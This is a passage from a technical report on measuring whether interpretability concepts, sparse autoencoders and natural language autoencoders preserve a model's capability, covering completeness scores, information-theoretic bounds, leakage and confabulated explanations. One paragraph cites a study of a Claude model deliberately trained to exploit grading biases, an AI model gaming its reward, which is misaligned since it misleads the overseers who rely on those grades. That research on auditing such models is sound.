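The score also depends on how finely the task divides its inputs. For example, a network might identify all of 200 equally common bird species, in 10 families of 20, using concepts that reveal only the family. If the task is to name the family, the concepts score 1. If the task is to name the species, the decoder is right 5% of the time and chance is 0.5%, so the same concepts score 0.045.

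*Concepts from Representations* (2026) offers some evidence that this matters less in practice. Accuracy nearly stopped improving at about 300 concepts, whether the dataset had 10, 100 or 200 classes. However, the method chose concepts that reconstructed the network's activations well, so they probably kept most distinctions, including those the task did not use. A vocabulary that people wrote for one task might not transfer to a finer-grained task.

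For language models, high completeness scores on review classification are weak evidence about general capability, because telling good reviews from bad ones requires far fewer distinctions than predicting the next token from a vocabulary of 256,000.

### Bounds from reconstruction error

In September 2026, Kůr and colleagues proved a result that connects completeness to splicing:

completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error.

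Each error is a root-mean-square distance over the inputs:

- Reconstruction error is the distance between the original activation and the one the decoder rebuilds.
- Fidelity error is the distance between the network's original output and its output with the rebuilt activation spliced in.
- Completeness error is the smallest distance from the original output that any predictor could achieve from the concept scores alone.

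L is the Lipschitz constant of the later layers, the largest factor by which they can magnify the distance between two activations. If L is 3 and the reconstruction error is 0.2, the fidelity error is at most 0.6. The first inequality holds because the decoder and later layers together are one of the possible predictors. Unlike Yeh and colleagues' score, the completeness error does not use true labels or correct for chance.

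The inequalities hold in only one direction. Suppose an activation consists of two unrelated numbers and the later layers use only the first. A concept that records the first number has a completeness error of zero, but no decoder can recover the second number from it, so the reconstruction error can be arbitrarily large. A small reconstruction error also guarantees little when L is large. Yeh and colleagues similarly note that deep networks can give very different outputs for nearly identical inputs.

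Kůr and colleagues measured how loose the bounds are on ResNet-50, an image classifier, using five methods to extract 5, 25 or 50 concepts. Just before the final layer, the fidelity error was about a quarter of its upper bound. At an earlier point, before the network averages over locations in the image, it was about a tenth. Most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that barely affect the output, and errors at different locations partly cancelled out. L was easy to calculate at both points, but in the middle of a deep network, multiplying the constants of all the later layers could give a much looser bound.

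Training replacements for the decoder and later layers reduced the output error by at most about 9%. So the choice of predictor seems to have mattered little in this experiment, though an untried predictor might have done better.

### The ceiling problem

A completeness score can rise from one generation of models to the next while the concepts fall further behind in relative terms. Take the network from the start of this section and a more accurate successor, again with chance at 10%:

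| | First model | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy | 90% | 98% |
| Accuracy from concepts | 82% | 90% |
| Completeness score | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Accuracy gap | 8 points | 8 points |
| Ratio of error rates | 1.8 | 5 |

Using only the concepts raises the number of errors per 100 cases from 10 to 18 with the first model and from 2 to 10 with its successor. From the first model to the successor, the completeness score improves slightly, the accuracy gap stays the same, and the ratio of error rates nearly triples.

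Algebra shows why the score misses this. Let e be the model's error rate and ρ the ratio of the concepts' error rate to it. The shortfall from a perfect score is

1 − completeness = e(ρ − 1) / (1 − e − chance).

As the model's error rate e approaches zero, the score's shortfall from 1 does too, unless ρ, the ratio of the concepts' error rate to the model's, grows roughly in proportion to 1/e. If the successor model's concepts had kept this ratio at 1.8, their accuracy would have been 96.4% and their score 0.98. A rising score on a test where models make few errors may therefore reflect only the models' improvement.

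The right measure depends on the use. The accuracy gap counts the extra mistakes caused by the restriction. It is the same for both models, so if every mistake costs the same amount of money, restricting the successor loses no more than restricting the first model. The error ratio matters more when a system is useful only if mistakes are rare, as in a long task where one mistake can spoil the result. If the steps are independent, the successor would complete ten in a row 82% of the time, but only 35% of the time when restricted to the concepts. For the first model, the figures are 35% and 14%.

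But the error ratio becomes unreliable as accuracy approaches 100%. On a test of 1,000 cases, the successor makes only about 20 errors, and a typical chance variation of four or five errors would move the ratio from 5 to roughly 4 or 6. Labeling mistakes in the test also distort the ratio. If 1% of the labels are wrong and count as errors for both the model and the concepts, the true error rates are about 1% and 9%, so the true ratio is about 9.

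## Information-theoretic measures of sufficiency

A decoder given only concept scores can't predict as well as one given the whole input, unless the scores keep everything relevant. With ideal decoders, the extra loss equals the information about the answer that the concept scores leave out. Loss gaps and completeness scores both estimate this quantity. The result assumes decoders with unlimited computing power, and it counts all the information in the concept scores, including any that the concept names don't describe.

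### Mutual information and excess loss

The entropy H(Y) of a target Y is the lowest average cross-entropy loss anyone can reach by guessing Y without evidence. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the lowest average loss for someone who knows the input X. The difference is the mutual information,

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

Mutual information is measured in bits if the logarithms have base 2 and in nats if they are natural, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. Concepts C that a network computes from X are sufficient for Y if I(C;Y) = I(X;Y).

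The link to loss takes only a few lines. A decoder that reads C has an average loss of H(Y|C) plus the average KL divergence between the true probabilities and its own. That divergence is never negative, so the ideal decoder outputs the true probabilities and has a loss of H(Y|C). An ideal decoder that reads X has a loss of H(Y|X). The excess loss is therefore

H(Y|C) − H(Y|X) = [H(Y) − H(Y|X)] − [H(Y) − H(Y|C)] = I(X;Y) − I(C;Y).

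Because C comes from X, someone who knows X learns nothing about Y from also knowing C, so H(Y|X) = H(Y|X,C). Substituting this on the left gives

H(Y|C) − H(Y|X,C) = I(X;Y|C),

which is the information X still provides about Y once C is known.

For example, let X be a picture of a playing card and Y its suit, with all four suits equally likely. The best loss is 2 bits without the picture and zero with it, so I(X;Y) is 2 bits. The vocabulary has one yes-or-no concept, "red". Knowing the colour leaves two equally likely suits, so the best loss using only this concept is 1 bit. The restriction therefore raises the best loss by 1 bit, or 0.69 nats, and lowers the probability assigned to the correct suit from 100% to 50%.

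The last step of the proof fails if the concept values come from people who knew something that isn't in X. In general,

I(X;Y) − I(C;Y) = I(X;Y|C) − I(C;Y|X),

and the final term is zero only when C adds nothing to X. Espinosa Zarlenga calls a concept set complete when I(X;Y|C) is close to zero, with C standing for the true concept labels. Koh and colleagues' bird labels meet that condition if they identify every species, even though a network loses information when it reads the attributes off photographs.

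### Loss gaps and completeness scores as estimates

With ideal decoders throughout, the loss with the activation destroyed would be H(Y), and the fraction of loss recovered would be

[H(Y) − H(Y|C)] / [H(Y) − H(Y|X)] = I(C;Y) / I(X;Y),

the share of the information that the concepts keep. For the cards it is one half. Zero ablation gives higher scores partly because it pushes the destroyed loss above H(Y), sometimes far above.

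A measured loss gap differs from I(X;Y|C) because neither decoder is ideal. The original model's excess loss is hard to estimate because nobody knows the entropy of text.

That unknown disappears if the target is the model's own output. Let Y be a token drawn from the model's predicted probabilities and X the activations at the spliced layer. The original model is then the ideal decoder, so the gap equals the average KL divergence from its predictions to the spliced model's, which can't be smaller than I(X;Y|C). For the Gemma-2-2B autoencoder in Neuronpedia's catalogue, this divergence was 0.10. Its latents therefore leave out at most about 0.10 nats per token of the activations' information about Y.

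Completeness scores use accuracy instead of cross-entropy, but a more general version of the identity covers them. Van Rooyen and Williamson (2014), in *Le Cam meets LeCun*, show that for any bounded loss, the extra loss from using features instead of the input is an average divergence between the probabilities of Y given the input and those given the features. The loss determines the divergence. Under cross-entropy it is the KL divergence, and its average is I(X;Y|C). If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the average is the drop in accuracy.

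Yeh and colleagues base their completeness score on the idea that complete concepts are sufficient statistics for the model's output. Sufficient concepts score 1, given a good enough decoder, but insufficient ones can too. Suppose a blood marker divides patients into two equal groups, one with a 10% chance of illness and the other with 40%, and none of the concepts captures the marker. The best guess for every patient is "healthy" whether or not the marker is known, so accuracy stays at 75% and the completeness score is 1. But the lowest achievable cross-entropy loss rises from 0.499 to 0.562 nats, because the concepts don't distinguish a 10% risk from a 40% risk.

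### Encrypted inputs and invertible codes

Mutual information doesn't depend on how hard the information is to extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of RSA, a widely used encryption scheme, with a known public key. Unlimited computation can recover the original text from the encrypted text, so both have the same mutual information with any label. If C is an encrypted copy of X, then I(X;Y|C) is zero and C is sufficient, even though a decoder that can't break the encryption would do no better than guessing.

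Any invertible code is also sufficient. A computer stores a photograph as a string of bits, which is also a single whole number. A vocabulary whose only concept is "the number of this photograph" would be sufficient for every question that could be answered from the photograph, although nobody could reason with it.

Computation can also make information easier to use. By the data processing inequality, no function of X has more mutual information with Y than X does, so a concept encoder cannot help an ideal decoder, though it can help a real one. *Data Checklist* (2024) compares this to learning from embeddings, the vectors a trained network assigns to words, which is easier than learning from the raw word sequences even though the embeddings contain no new information.

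### Usable information

Xu and colleagues replace the ideal decoder with the best one in a stated class V, such as linear classifiers or networks of a certain size. The conditional V-entropy is the lowest average loss within the class,

H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f(Y|X)],

where "inf" means the lowest value that the class can reach or approach. Usable information is the reduction from the best loss without evidence, H_V(Y|∅):

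I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

The class V must allow a decoder to ignore its input, so that usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible decoder, the formula gives ordinary mutual information. If V contains linear predictors with errors of fixed variance, it gives the amount of the target's variance that linear regression can explain. Usable information is close to zero for the encrypted copy when V is a realistic class of decoders.

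Unlike mutual information, usable information is asymmetric. Multiplying two large primes is easy, while recovering them from the product is believed to be hard, so the primes provide much more usable information about the product than the product does about them.

There are two ways to carry the excess-loss identity over to bounded decoders, and they can give different answers. One is the net cost of replacing the input with concepts, H_V(Y|C) − H_V(Y|X). The other is conditional usable information,

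I_V(X→Y|C) = H_V(Y|C) − H_V(Y|C,X),

which *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes as the information usable beyond what another variable already provides.

For example, let X be two coin flips and Y whether they differ, and let V be logistic regression, which can only add up weighted evidence. The flips give V no usable information about Y, so its loss is 1 bit. A single concept, "the flips differ", reduces the loss to zero. The net cost is −1 bit, because the encoder has done a computation that the decoder could not. The conditional usable information is zero, because the raw flips add nothing once the concept is available. The net cost is closer to a capability cost, and it can be negative, like the gap on the x-rays. Conditional usable information is better for checking whether anything is missing from the vocabulary.

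The choice of V depends on the purpose. When the goal is to estimate a capability cost, V should contain decoders about as powerful as the layers that would otherwise process the activation. A much simpler class, such as short decision rules, is better for estimating what a person could conclude from the concepts.

### Description length

A bounded decoder must also be learned from data, and some representations require far more data than others. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures this with a communication problem. Alice and Bob both have a set of representations, but only Alice has the labels, and she must send them to Bob in as few bits as possible.

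In their online code, Alice sends the first t₁ labels without compression, using log₂ K bits for each when there are K possible labels. Alice and Bob then train identical classifiers on those labels, and Alice uses the classifier to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat. The total length is

L = t₁·log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(labels in block i+1),

where p_i is the classifier trained on the first i blocks. If a small sample is enough to learn the labels, later blocks need few bits and the code is short. A second method, the variational code, charges directly for describing the classifier's weights, and it gave similar results.

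Voita and Titov tested this on ELMo, an early language model, by training classifiers to read a word's part of speech from its activations. They compared this task with a control task in which each distinct word had a random tag.

| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags (kilobits) | Code length, random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
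| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the classifier was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the code for the random tags was 75% longer. The activations identify the word, so they contain the information needed for either task, but the classifier has to memorise the random tags word by word. Accuracy alone would suggest that layer 0 represents random tags better than real ones. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the same two codes and uses description-length probes for language models.

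Description length would also show whether concepts make a task easier to learn, but the result depends on the amount of data. Suppose a decoder that reads activations needs 1 bit per label for the first 10,000 labels and 0.1 bits per label after that, while a decoder that reads concepts needs 1 bit per label for only the first 1,000 and then 0.2 bits. The concepts give the shorter total code until the dataset reaches 82,000 labels, after which the activations do. As the dataset grows, the difference per label approaches the difference in final loss, which is 0.1 bits. Researchers with few labels could therefore conclude that concepts improve performance when they would reduce it with more data.

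### Epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, separate what a learner with limited computation can learn from what looks random to it. They consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data, and generate samples, within a time limit T. The best program minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the second term is the expected number of bits needed to encode the data with it. The length of the best program is the epiplexity, S_T. The second term for that program is the time-bounded entropy, H_T.

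A secure pseudorandom generator shows how this differs from Shannon's theory. Such a generator might stretch a random 256-bit seed into a million bits that no efficient program can tell from random ones. The Shannon entropy of the output is at most 256 bits, because the seed determines the output. Finzi and colleagues prove that for such generators the time-bounded entropy, which measures the randomness an efficient observer finds, is close to the full length of the output, while the epiplexity, which measures the structure that observer can learn, is close to a small constant.

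Epiplexity is estimated from training runs because searching through all programs is infeasible. The simple estimate is the area between a model's loss curve and its final loss. Voita and Titov use essentially the same calculation to get a classifier's description length from their online code. A more rigorous method, usually 2 to 10 times slower, trains a student model on text generated by a teacher model and adds up the KL divergences between them. The simple estimate is typically several times larger, but both methods rank datasets in mostly the same order.

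In one experiment, language models learned to predict the result of applying a simple rule 48 times to a row of cells. One rule produced periodic patterns, and the models learned it quickly. Another produced cells that looked random, and the loss never fell. A third produced moving structures that collide, and the loss fell slowly as the models learned more about these structures. Only the third had high epiplexity. At equal compute, web text had more epiplexity than chess games or small photographs, and over 99% of the information in the photographs was random.

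Epiplexity measures how much structure a learner acquires, so it doesn't measure capability cost. The conditional version, S_T(Y|X), is the length of the best program for predicting Y from X. It could fall when concepts replace the input, either because the concepts discard structure or because the concept encoder has already done part of the computation. Finzi and colleagues also point out that the structure may be irrelevant to a given task.

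The time-bounded entropy is more useful here. The difference H_T(Y|C) − H_T(Y|X) is an excess loss at a fixed amount of computation, which is close to the definition of capability cost at the start of this report. Usable information restricts only which decoders are allowed, and the allowed set could include one that is infeasible to train. Under a time limit, a program must either contain the trained weights, which makes it long, or do the training itself, which takes time. The comparison would have to count the concept encoder's computation too, or the encoder could do unlimited work outside the limit.

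### All decision problems at once

So far there has been one target, but a vocabulary that is sufficient for one task can fail another. In bridge, hearts and spades are the major suits. Consider the concepts "red" and "major" for the same playing cards:

| Task | Error from the picture | Error from "red" | Error from "major" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the colour | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Major or minor? | 0% | 50% | 0% |
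| Name the suit | 0% | 50% | 50% |

Both concepts have 1 bit of mutual information with the suit, but which one is better depends on the task.

In 1951, the statistician David Blackwell compared sources of evidence across all tasks. One source ranks above another if it allows an expected loss at least as low in every decision problem. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) explains that this holds exactly when adding noise to the higher-ranked source can produce the lower-ranked one. A picture of a card ranks above the concepts "red" and "major" because it determines both. Neither concept ranks above the other, since adding noise to one cannot produce the other.

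Even with a single target, the effect of leaving out a variable depends on the decision being made. In the blood-marker example, leaving out the marker did not affect the accuracy of guessing who was ill. Suppose that treating a patient incurs a loss of 1 and leaving an illness untreated incurs a loss of 5. The best policy with the marker treats only the high-risk group, for an average loss of 0.75, while the best policy without it treats everyone, for a loss of 1.

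Lucien Le Cam's deficiency measures how far one source of evidence falls short of another, which Blackwell's ranking does not. It is the smallest worst-case error, across the possible states of the world, with which the second source can be simulated from the first. *Le Cam theory on the comparison of statistical models* (2016) relates the deficiency to expected loss. If the deficiency is ε, then for every loss function with values between 0 and 1, any decision rule that uses the second source has a counterpart using the first whose expected loss is at most ε higher. *Unique Informations and Deficiencies* (2018) uses a weighted deficiency, which averages the error over the states instead of taking the worst, and treats a small value as approximate sufficiency.

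Van Rooyen and Williamson apply this to learned features and let the target vary as well. They prove that reconstructing the input is the hardest task. For losses between 0 and 1, a decoder can guess the input from the concepts and then act as if the guess were correct. The extra loss is zero when the guess is right and at most 1 when it is wrong. So the extra loss on any task is at most the probability of a wrong reconstruction, and the task of naming the input reaches that limit.

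When only the suit varies, the label "red" allows a correct reconstruction half the time, so performance on any task can drop by at most 0.5. With a full deck of 52 cards, the best guess is right once in 26 times, and the limit rises to 0.96. For photographs or activations, exact reconstruction is almost never possible, so the limit guarantees almost nothing. Exact reconstruction is also far more than most uses require. For example, the average of many measurements with normally distributed errors of known size is sufficient for estimating the true value, even though it doesn't reveal the individual measurements.

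Van Rooyen and Williamson acknowledge this and suggest limiting the range of losses and tasks, which they call an open problem. *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (2026) limits them to a single declared problem with fixed actions and a fixed loss. It measures how much the best expected loss rises when a controller sees a learned summary instead of the full state. This is practical but loses the guarantee for other problems. A general-purpose AI system has no complete list of tasks, so a realistic test would use a large, varied sample and report the worst results along with the average.

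### Leakage as a measurement error

All these measures use the exact concept scores, so leakage distorts the results. Suppose an encoder gives "red" a score of 0.93 for hearts, 0.91 for diamonds, 0.09 for spades and 0.07 for clubs. Every score is correct when rounded to yes or no. But the exact scores identify the suit, so the measured loss from using the one-word vocabulary is zero instead of 1 bit. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* distinguishes sufficient representations, which keep all the information about a variable, from minimal ones, which keep nothing else. These scores are sufficient for the colour but not minimal.

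A sufficiency figure should therefore come with the number of bits the scores could carry. Ten yes-or-no findings on an x-ray carry at most 10 bits, while ten scores stored as 16-bit numbers could carry 160. In a sparse autoencoder with 64 of 18,432 latents active, the choice of which ones are active could carry about 611 bits per token, before counting how strongly each is active. Identifying one token out of 256,000 takes only 18 bits. The latents could therefore carry a lot of information that their names don't describe, though this capacity doesn't prove that they do.

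Rounding the scores limits how much information they can carry, but it also removes legitimate information. If a card is blurred, a score of 0.6 for "red" correctly expresses doubt about the colour, and rounding it to "yes" discards that doubt. A researcher could report the loss with scores rounded to one bit, two bits and so on, and with unrounded scores. One-bit scores would tend to overstate the loss due to the vocabulary, and unrounded scores would tend to understate it.

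Leakage can hide a large drop in accuracy caused by restricting a model to human concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga trained bottleneck models on the bird photographs with only 22 concepts. A model without leakage identified 47.6% of the birds correctly, while a model with 500 additional unlabelled units reached 73.3% with almost the same accuracy on the concepts. The higher figure measures the 22 concepts plus an unrestricted side channel, much like the residual channel in Steerling-8B. When an ideal decoder can read the side channel as well as the concepts, its loss falls by at most I(X;Y|C), so the reduction gives a lower bound on the information the concepts leave out.

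Two recent measures try to detect leakage directly. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, estimate how much the predicted concepts ĉ reveal about the label beyond the true concepts c:

I(Y;ĉ|c) = H(Y|c) − H(Y|ĉ,c).

The leakage estimate is the difference in loss between a classifier trained on the true concepts and one trained on both sets. On artificial data with known sources of leakage, the estimate usually fell as leakage was reduced, but how reliably it fell depended on the type of classifier.

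*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti et al., 2025) defines one score for the extra information that predicted concepts carry about the label and another for the extra information they carry about other concepts. Both scores compare the mutual information of predicted concepts with that of true ones. The scores predicted well how models responded when people corrected their concepts. Because the label score considers one concept at a time, it can miss information spread across several. For example, two leaked coin flips may together determine the label even if neither alone reveals anything about it.

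A low leakage score also doesn't show that a model is restricted to its concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues computed the label score for four designs, with one training run each. Three scored between 0.05 and 0.11. The fourth scored 0.002, but only because it predicts the label from the image and bypasses its concepts.

Concept scores may leak information even when they are binary. Parisini and colleagues say that leakage is impossible by definition when the scores are binary and the concept encoder and final classifier are trained separately, but Makonnen and colleagues cite earlier work that found leakage, though weaker, with binary scores. The disagreement partly reflects different definitions. If an encoder sometimes misses the red in hearts but never in diamonds, its mistakes carry information about the suit, even though nobody trained it to convey that information.

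### Estimating information in high dimensions

Mutual information is hard to estimate from samples when the data have thousands of dimensions, as activations do. Xu and colleagues review the problems with existing methods. One popular estimator can't exceed the logarithm of the batch size, which is 10 bits for a batch of 1,024 examples. Another has a variance that grows at least exponentially with the true mutual information.

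Usable information is easier to estimate because its definition already limits the decoder. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the sampling error that depends on the complexity of the decoder class and the number of examples. Even with a million independent examples and log-probabilities between −12.5 and 12.5 nats, the part of the bound that doesn't depend on the decoder class is about 0.07 nats at 95% confidence, which is about the size of the loss gap in many spliced autoencoders. The actual error is probably much smaller.

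Subtracting the losses of two trained decoders avoids estimating mutual information directly, but either decoder may be poorly trained. Makonnen and colleagues obtained a few negative leakage estimates for this reason, although the true value can't be negative. The KL divergence from the model's own predictions is safer because only one decoder is imperfect. Apart from sampling error, it can only overstate what the concept scores leave out.

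## Measures in which the human-readable explanation must do the work

When researchers splice a sparse autoencoder into a model, the later layers receive exact values for latents that people may be unable to describe. The resulting loss gap measures the performance lost by using a learned dictionary, which may be larger or smaller than the performance lost by using human concepts. To measure the latter, researchers must rebuild the activation from explanations that people can read.

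In 2024, OpenAI tested explanations made of lists of token patterns and recovered little of the model's performance from them. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, from May 2026, rebuild activations from short English texts and recover 60 to 80% of the activations' variance. That figure is weak evidence about capability, and it doesn't depend much on whether the texts are true.

### A learned dictionary and a human vocabulary

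After a sparse autoencoder is trained, people or other models name its latents, usually by reading the passages where each one is most active. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that the usual check is how well a name predicts the latent's activity on other text, so a name can pass even if it captures only something correlated with the latent.

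Explanations of features are often too broad. Gao and colleagues, in their work on the GPT-4 autoencoder, cite a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but it gets a high score on an automated test that mostly rewards covering every case where the feature is active.

Suppose this feature has a value of 3 after those two phrases and 0 elsewhere, and that a fifth of all uses of "stop" are in those phrases. Someone who knew only the explanation would have to predict the same value for every "stop". The best choice is the average, 0.6, which leaves 80% of the feature's squared activity unexplained. Splicing uses the true values, so its loss would not include this error.

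A dictionary can also lack concepts that people have. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes an experiment on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit supposed biases in how AI answers are graded, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Agents investigating the model with a sparse autoencoder found latents for individual biases, including the chocolate one, but none for the general idea of exploiting grading biases, which a short English phrase can express.

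### Explanation reconstruction

Gao and colleagues asked how much performance a model would lose if it used only the parts that people can interpret. Their test, explanation reconstruction, replaces every latent's true value with a value predicted from its explanation.

The experiment used GPT-2 small and an automatic method called Neuron to Graph. For each latent, the method takes up to 16 passages where the latent is active and finds the shortest ending of each passage that still activates the latent at half strength or more. It then replaces tokens that don't affect the activation with wildcards. The explanation is the resulting collection of token patterns.

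On new text, the patterns give a simulated value s for the latent. The researchers multiply it by a constant,

c = E[s·a] / E[s²],

where a is the latent's true value. This choice of c minimises the average of (a − c·s)². In the "stop" example, s is 1 at every "stop" and c is 0.6. The autoencoder's decoder turns the simulated values into an activation, which the researchers splice in at layer 8 before measuring the loss.

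The loss was lowest for autoencoders that had many latents but few active at a time. In the best case, the model did better than a bigram model, which predicts each token from the previous token alone. But the simulated values recovered only a small part of what the autoencoder's real values preserved.

The test is well designed because it penalizes explanations that are too broad as well as those that are too narrow. The first kind adds activity where there should be none, the second leaves activity out, and both errors raise the loss. Because the result is a loss, a researcher could also convert it to a share of compute retained, as OpenAI did for the GPT-4 autoencoder. The test's weakness is that token patterns can't express an idea like sarcasm. Much of the lost performance probably comes from this limit and would return with good English descriptions. Gao and colleagues used patterns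 because checking English explanations with GPT-4 was extremely expensive.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder uses two language models and no dictionary. The verbalizer describes an activation in text, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from that text alone. Slava Chalnev independently developed nearly the same design.

1. Researchers run the target model on a passage and take the activation at one token, usually about two-thirds of the way through the layers. They scale it to length 1.
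2. The verbalizer is a copy of the target model. Its prompt asks for a description of a vector, and the activation takes the place of one token's embedding in that prompt. The verbalizer then writes four or five snippets of text, under 500 tokens in total.
3. The reconstructor is another copy, cut off after the layer that the activation came from. It reads the text, and a learned linear map with an offset converts its own activation at the last token into an estimate of the original.

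Untrained copies produced nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" where each one breaks off. They trained the verbalizer to write these guesses and the reconstructor to read them. After this warm start, the two together typically explained 30 to 40% of the variance.

They then trained both parts together, the reconstructor by ordinary regression and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original. This objective doesn't require readable text, but the warm start and a penalty for drifting from its style keep the text in fluent English.

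The score is the variance explained, 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖², where h is the original activation, ĥ the rebuilt one and h̄ the average activation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report scores of 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models, with the two Haiku models close together and Opus 4.6 lower. Zhang and Turner (2026) put the Opus score at 0.61 in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*. For open models, the model card *nla qwen2.5 7b L20 av* gives a figure for Anthropic's Qwen2.5-7B version, and the developer ceselder gives one for a newer Qwen model in *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*.

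| Target model | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 and Haiku 4.5 | between 0.6 and 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.61 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.78 |

These scores don't show which model's activations are easiest to put into words, because the training budgets differed. Gemma's score rose from 0.38 to 0.71 during a day and a half of training on 16 GPUs, and scores grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps. Zhang and Turner got 0.70 for Qwen2.5-7B with a fifth of Anthropic's documents. Closely related models are easier to compare, since *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) finds that one autoencoder works on lightly fine-tuned versions of its target model with little loss in variance explained.

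### Why variance explained doesn't convert into capability

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't report the next-token loss when rebuilt activations replace the original ones, and the follow-up studies discussed below evaluate the texts in other ways.

The closest experiment used a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The text explanation of Opus 4.6's activation at the line break suggested that the model planned to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the text to be about a mouse, rebuilt an activation from the edited text and substituted it for the original. This didn't change what Opus 4.6 wrote. For Haiku 3.5, they used an autoencoder for the layer where earlier work had located the planning, and the same procedure consistently made the model write "mouse". The Haiku 3.5 result shows that a rebuilt activation can carry a usable plan, but the experiment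 tested only one word at one position.

As with sparse autoencoders, variance explained can't replace a spliced loss, because it doesn't measure how much the later layers use each part of the activation. Suppose 75% of the variance reflects the topic of a passage and 25% reflects the next word. A text that gives only the topic would score 0.75 whether the later layers used only the topic, which would make the splice harmless, or only the next word, which would make it useless.

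Splicing also has two practical obstacles. First, the texts describe activations scaled to length 1, so the splice needs a length from another source. The poetry experiment used the original activation's length, so one number bypassed the text. Second, if only one position goes through text, the later layers can recover missing information from neighbouring positions through attention. A strict test has to replace the activation at every position. At 500 tokens of explanation per activation, 1,000 passages of 128 tokens would take 64 million tokens. The verbalizers for small open models write at most 150 tokens per activation, which reduces the total to about 19 million. That seems feasible, so the lack of such a test is surprising.

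### False statements that help reconstruction

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, split the texts from Anthropic's four released autoencoders into separate claims and had a language model check each claim against the passage. The passage contradicted or failed to support 76 to 93% of the claims. Yet a language model given only the texts correctly answered 79 to 86% of questions about features of the passages such as topic and tense. It also picked the true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

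False claims can be informative because they are often close to the truth. One passage gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. Its explanation contained three invented names, including "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". These still conveyed that the passage was about someone's real name, and perhaps part of how that name was spelled.

Lek and colleagues also trained new autoencoders on three open models. They combined the rate of unsupported claims and the number of writing faults into one index, which rose with variance explained (correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90). Since both quantities rise during training, these correlations don't show that better reconstruction causes worse texts. Zhang and Turner likewise found that the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B.

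Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, however, found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat for the Claude models, although writing quality declined. Their texts were also more accurate. For Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details. The difference may come from the models, the training or the judges. Anthropic advises reading the texts for themes and trusting a specific claim more when it recurs across neighbouring tokens.

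Another experiment by Zhang and Turner casts more doubt on the score as a measure of human concepts. They repeated the warm start with descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false. After reinforcement learning, only 0.7% of the resulting autoencoder's claims were plausible, yet it explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for the normal one.

They offer two explanations. Most of the score may come from the snippet about the passage's last token, since even the false descriptions usually quoted that token correctly. An autoencoder trained on that snippet alone reached 0.67. If so, a high score requires little more than the last token and a rough theme. Alternatively, the reconstructor may have learned how particular falsehoods relate to the true content. If so, the words work as a code, and the score doesn't measure what they mean to people.

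### What squared error leaves out

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training objective. All the vectors have length 1, so the squared distance between an activation h and an estimate u is 2 − 2h·u. Many activations could have led to the same text. If their mean is μ, the average squared distance is 2 − 2μ·u, and its lowest possible value is 2 − 2‖μ‖. The text therefore affects the reward only through the mean of the activations that fit it.

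Variance explained can miss information that a text contains. Suppose an activation points north, south, east or west with equal probability. A text that rules out north and south gives one bit of information. But east and west average to zero, just as all four directions do, so the best possible variance explained doesn't change.

Flow-NLA instead gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the text, and rewards texts that help it remove the noise. If the noisy copy points roughly north-east, "east or west" is now useful because it rules out north. Compared with ordinary training, the share of claims that were unsupported fell from 84% to 72% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 78% to 61% for Gemma-3-12B and from 81% to 73% for Apertus-v1.5-8B, while the texts stayed about as informative. Most claims were still unsupported.

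### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that even a perfect reconstruction wouldn't show that a text is a correct explanation. They imagine a text stating that an activation occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to rebuild the activation. If so, replacing the second claim with a false account of the activation's purpose needn't lower the reconstruction score.

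They prefer tests that intervene on the model. In earlier work, researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas, then replaced its internal representation of Texas with one of California. The model answered "Sacramento", which is direct evidence of what the representation does.

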